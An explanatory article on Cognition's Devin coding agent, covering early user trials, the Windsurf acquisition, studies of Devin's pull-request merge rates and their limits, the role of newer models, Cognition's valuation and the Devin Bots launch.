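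The Stanford researcher subscribed for a month and used Devin with Arjun Inamdar, an undergraduate new to the project, to prepare research code for release. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* sorts failures by cause and gives no success rate. Its categories, which the researcher's group had developed from recordings of people working with other agents, include poor communication with the user, losing track of the state of the work, bad planning, and ignorance of what the available tools and services allow. Devin's day on Railway is a clear example of the last. The researcher argues that benchmarks miss such failures because they fix the task in advance, whereas real users change their minds and know things they have not written down.

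The researcher wrote this essay after reading the Answer.AI report, drew on its cases and was building a rival kind of agent, designed to consult its user throughout, so the essay is not a fully independent replication. It is also more favorable to Devin than the other accounts. The researcher called Devin "a solid step in making agents truly useful" and said it was the only agent, outside the researcher's own work, that had been usable across multiple sessions.

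### Common ground, and a product since replaced

All three groups liked working with Devin at first but found that it needed supervision. The two that published results saw it succeed mainly on small, self-contained jobs, and both saw it persist with approaches that had reached a dead end. They disagreed about whether Devin, with those faults, was worth $500 a month. Answer.AI judged it by whether it finished the job, the standard set in the launch post, and went back to other tools. Liquid AI's engineer stopped expecting Devin to finish jobs and found a use for its half-finished work.

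Wu has since described the same problem in the interview with Anthropic. He said that before today's models, the main failing of agents was inconsistency. Some runs worked, but quality fell over long sessions and "it just wasn't reliable enough to trust autonomously". He was speaking of agents in general and had a newer product to sell, but Devin was the agent he knew best, and Cognition had presented it in 2024 as able to work on its own.

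Cognition also responded to the complaint about predictability. From April 2025, Devin could rate its confidence in completing a task as red, orange or green, and Cognition made such ratings a main feature of Devin 2.1 in May. The ratings help only if tasks marked green succeed far more often than those marked red.

These trials all tested older versions of Devin than the one now on sale. In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt the agent around a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that December it removed the old version from the menu for its enterprise customers. In later documentation, Cognition gives the rule of thumb that if a task would take a person three hours or less, Devin "can most likely do it". By that rule, Devin should now be able to write the feature that took a member of the Answer.AI team 90 minutes.

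## Use at scale, the Windsurf acquisition and Cognition's growth

Answer.AI's testers went back to tools like Cursor, in which a programmer directs each step. Six months after they published their report, Cognition bought Windsurf, one of Cursor's main rivals.

### Three deals for one startup

Windsurf, founded in 2021 under the name Codeium, made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In May 2025 it entered exclusive talks with OpenAI, which had offered $3 billion for the company. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude models in early June, with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that "it would be odd for us to sell Claude to OpenAI". The OpenAI deal then fell through, partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers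 Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

On Friday 11 July, OpenAI confirmed that its exclusivity period for buying Windsurf had expired, as Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. The same day, Google announced that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers. Google paid about $2.4 billion in compensation and licence fees and got a non-exclusive right to use some of Windsurf's technology, but no stake in the company. Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, took over the company, which still had its product and most of its 250 staff. "People were crying," he said later in Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). After a weekend of negotiations, Cognition agreed on Monday 14 July to buy the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed price.

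Cognition got the Windsurf editor, the brand and a sales team. According to Verdict, it also got $82 million in annual recurring revenue, more than 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. Yespress, a site that profiles startups, says Devin's annualized revenue had grown from $1 million to $73 million in nine months. If that figure dates from around the time of the deal, Cognition bought a business with slightly more revenue than its own.

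The editor also made up for a weakness in Devin. An agent that works alone saves much less time when it gets only most of the way through a job and someone has to work out what it did. Liquid AI's engineer had found Devin useful only after learning to split up tasks and complete them by hand, and an editor is the natural place for that work. Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted* quotes Cognition's plan, in which a developer would plan the work in the editor, hand parts of it to several Devins, write the most important parts personally and then "stitch it all back together". Cognition later connected the editor to Devin's cloud sessions, and in June 2026 it changed Windsurf's name to Devin Desktop. New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?* describes the result as a command center for agents.

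The deal gave Windsurf's staff less security than it first seemed to. Cognition had promised that all of them would share in the proceeds, and it dropped the waiting periods on their shares. Within three weeks it cut 30 jobs, Shibu (2025) reports, and then offered the remaining 200 or so people nine months' salary to leave. Mascarenhas and Huang's *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff* bases its account of the offer on a company email. Cognition told those who stayed to expect six-day, 80-hour weeks.

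### How often people merge Devin's work

By late 2025, Devin had enough users that its record covered thousands of pull requests. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which Cognition wrote eighteen months after the launch in the style of an employee appraisal, reported that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition did not explain which pull requests it had counted.

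Cognition's review called Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Devin could document millions of lines of old code and answer engineers' questions about them. It did best on coding tasks that had clear requirements and a checkable result, and that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. One bank had Devin convert a very large set of data-processing files from a proprietary format, at three to four hours a file instead of 30 to 40. But Cognition, which had launched Devin as a software engineer, conceded that it could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish using its own judgement, and that it usually got worse when users gave it more instructions partway through.

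Outsiders can check part of Devin's record because the agent opens pull requests on GitHub from its own account. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) used this public activity to build AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. In projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), maintainers merged 48.9% of Devin's pull requests, compared with 76.8% of those by humans, 65.3% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 38.2% of those by GitHub Copilot. Devin's rejected pull requests stayed open for a median of 94 hours, compared with 28 hours for rejected human ones, so people may have abandoned some of Devin's without judging the code.

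*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later release of AIDev and found that projects merged 61.6% of Devin's changes, the lowest share among the five agents. Devin was the only one whose share rose steadily, by about 0.8 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. In the final 11 weeks, when all five agents were in use, it tied with Copilot at 68.0%. It was weak at bug fixing, where projects merged 45.6% of its changes but 83.0% of Codex's. Cognition had based its 2024 claim to a lead on SWE-bench, which consists largely of bug fixes.

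The largest count comes from Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents' public activity on GitHub. Its *Devin* page lists a merge rate of 70.4% for the eight weeks to 18 October 2026.

| Counted by | Period | Devin's pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | December 2024 to June 2025 | 2,729 in popular public projects | 48.9% |
| Pinna and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | 2,252 that were closed and had drawn a comment or review | 61.6% |
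| Cognition | 2025 | Not stated | 67% |
| Amplifying | June to August 2026 | 63,599 on public GitHub | 60.3% |
| Amplifying | August to October 2026 | 83,590 on public GitHub | 70.4% |

These rows do not form a trend. The first two overlap almost completely in time and draw on the same dataset, but they differ by 13 points because the researchers filtered it differently. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests on which someone other than the creator had commented. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, so a comment from the developer who assigned the task was enough. Codex opens them from the developer's account, so someone else had to comment. The filter therefore selects different kinds of pull request for the two agents.

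Like the other studies, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (July 2026) found that Devin trailed its main rivals. The odds of a merge were about seven times as high for Claude's pull requests as for Devin's, and nearly four times as high for Codex's. But comparisons between agents are also skewed because more of Devin's failures are on record. Devin works in the cloud and delivers its attempts as pull requests, while a developer who runs Claude on a laptop can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.

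A few strict or lenient projects could shift Devin's rate considerably, because its 2,729 pull requests in Li and colleagues' sample came from only 130 projects. That is an average of 21 each, compared with six for Codex (the writer's own calculation). Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open lies between projects, even after allowing for the agent and the type of change. Projects also differ more in how often they reject agents' work than in how often they reject people's.

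### What a merge rate leaves out

An agent's merge rate can rise without the agent improving, because users learn to avoid giving it tasks it does badly. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its small text corrections merged and 40% of its new features. If its users go from an even split to four corrections for every feature, its merge rate rises from 65% to 80%. Pinna and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap between real tasks, with merge rates across all five agents of 82% for documentation and 66% for new features. However, easier tasks probably don't explain the rise in Devin's merge rate in their data, because new features grew by about ten percentage points as a share of its work over the period.

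A merge rate also counts a one-line correction the same as a month-long migration, and it does not show whether Devin or a person made the change acceptable. Amplifying notes that many of the commits (saved changes) in Devin's pull requests are in the developer's name, so some of the merged work is partly human. A merge rate can also understate Devin's usefulness. When Liquid AI's engineer ran several Devins on one problem, the discarded attempts would have lowered the rate even though the method worked.

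The most serious gap is that many merges have no visible review. In Amplifying's latest count, only 13.1% of Devin's merged pull requests had any review on record, and some of those reviews came from bots. In a smaller sample, half of Devin's merged changes took 23 minutes or less from opening to merge. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests from five agents were merged within six minutes. The developer may have watched the agent work or tested the result without leaving a record. But a quick merge into a developer's own hobby project is much weaker evidence of quality than approval by maintainers as strict as those in METR's study. Review is more common where more people depend on the code. In projects that a company owns or that have at least ten stars, someone other than the author reviewed 51.6% of Devin's merged changes.

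Amplifying's merge rate for Devin rose ten points in about two months. Over roughly the same time, the number of people behind Devin's latest 12,600 or so pull requests fell from 1,756 to 1,220. A shift towards heavier users, who know what Devin can do, might account for much of the increase. Amplifying's figures also leave out private code, where Cognition's large customers do most of their work.

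Cognition has tried to measure the benefit more directly, in hours saved. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* reports 126 users' estimates of how long the work in 258 of their Devin sessions would have taken without it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Pinna and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower while the developers believed they had become faster.

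### How much the models explain

Cognition's staff attribute much of Devin's progress to the models it runs on. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, discussed the company's founding bet that agents should work in the cloud for hours at a time. According to the article, "the models weren't there yet" during Cognition's first year, which included Devin's launch.

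Cognition co-founder Walden Yan gave a similar account in Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast recorded in 2026. He said that adapting Devin to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 had largely meant removing parts the better model no longer needed, and that the latest Claude Opus and GPT models were a bigger step because people found they could leave the agent alone. Devin's share of the commits to Cognition's own code rose from 16% in January 2026 to 80% in March. By May it was 89%, with other agents writing the rest, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026). Cognition's engineers have an incentive to use their own product, but that doesn't by itself explain the increase, because they had the same incentive in January.

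Cole Murray, Yan's guest on the podcast, built a free alternative to Devin, so he is better placed to separate the models' effect from the product's. He dated the change to December 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could turn a good specification into a finished pull request with little help. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer with almost forty years' experience, dates the change to about the same time and does not credit Devin. If users of competing tools all saw a sudden improvement within weeks of the same model releases, the models are the most likely cause.

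The models of late 2025 can't be the whole explanation, because the rise from 34% to 67% in Cognition's review came before them. Cognition attributed part of that rise to Devin's better understanding of large code bases. Wu told Anthropic that 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into the product, because the prompts, tools and safeguards all have to change with each new model. The SWE-agent experiments of 2024 had already shown how much this kind of design can improve the same model's performance.

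The newer models also let agents work on a job for longer. Alberti said that before Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". He said he left Fable 5 working when he went to bed and found eight hours of real progress in the morning. Anthropic published the interview to promote the model, but his description of earlier agents is still hard to reconcile with the claims in Devin's March 2024 launch post.

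### Revenue and valuation

Cognition's valuation has grown almost fortyfold since April 2024, when it was $2 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) gives the March 2025 valuation, citing Bloomberg, and Yespress gives the September 2025 valuation. Cognition announced the later valuations in its May post, in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and in a post of 3 December (2026).

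| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $4 billion | Not given | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | $73 million (Devin only) | Yespress |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | Cognition |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | Cognition |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | Cognition |

*Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the December round brought in more than $3 billion and was the company's third of the year. In all three rounds, investors valued the company at a little over 50 times run-rate revenue (the writer's own calculation). The valuation has tripled since May, almost exactly in line with sales, and at such a high multiple investors are betting that this growth will continue.

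Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, so it can fall as quickly as it rises. Since 2025, Cognition's figure has also combined Devin's sales with those of the former Windsurf business. Cognition's announcements omit its costs, which include payments to the companies whose models it uses. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell their own coding agents. While the December round was still under negotiation, the technology critic Ed Zitron asked "why does this company need $5bn" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*).

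The revenue is good evidence that businesses find the current product worth paying for. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October 2026 that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin. She added that the bank had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year "as a consequence". Exaggerating to investors is risky, so her statement is more persuasive than Cognition's quote from an engineer at Mercor, an AI hiring company, who called a 10- to 15-fold productivity gain "a lower bound". But Citigroup's engineers are using a product built on models that did not exist in 2024, so their use of it doesn't show that the Devin in the launch video could do an Upwork job.

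### Devin beside human engineers

On 17 November 2026 Cognition introduced Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents for days or weeks. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, gives the example of a Bot told to build an Android version of an iPhone app. It divides the work among Devins and updates the Android app whenever the iPhone version changes. The Bot joins the team's Slack as a member, has its own budget and contacts a person when it is stuck or needs a decision. In its December post, Cognition returned to the language of 2024, calling its agents "a team of coworkers".

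People still set the goals. Wu told Shao that software is becoming "self-driving", but that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". One job Cognition lists for Bots is to keep a program's response time under 150 milliseconds for all but the slowest 1% of requests. Cognition's review had said Devin works best on jobs with a precise target and a measurable result, and this job has both.

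Wu now presents Devin as a way for engineers to do more. "We've never thought about it as replacing humans," he said in TechCrunch's *Cognition's Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn't replace humans* (2026). The launch post partly supports him, since it called Devin a teammate. But it also called Devin a software engineer, and many readers understandably took that to mean it could do the whole job. In September 2026 Cognition wrote that engineers will increasingly act as architects, setting goals and priorities for agents to carry out. That could still leave less work for people, whatever Wu intends. Citigroup's savings came from work it used to buy from outside vendors, and programmers presumably did some of that work.
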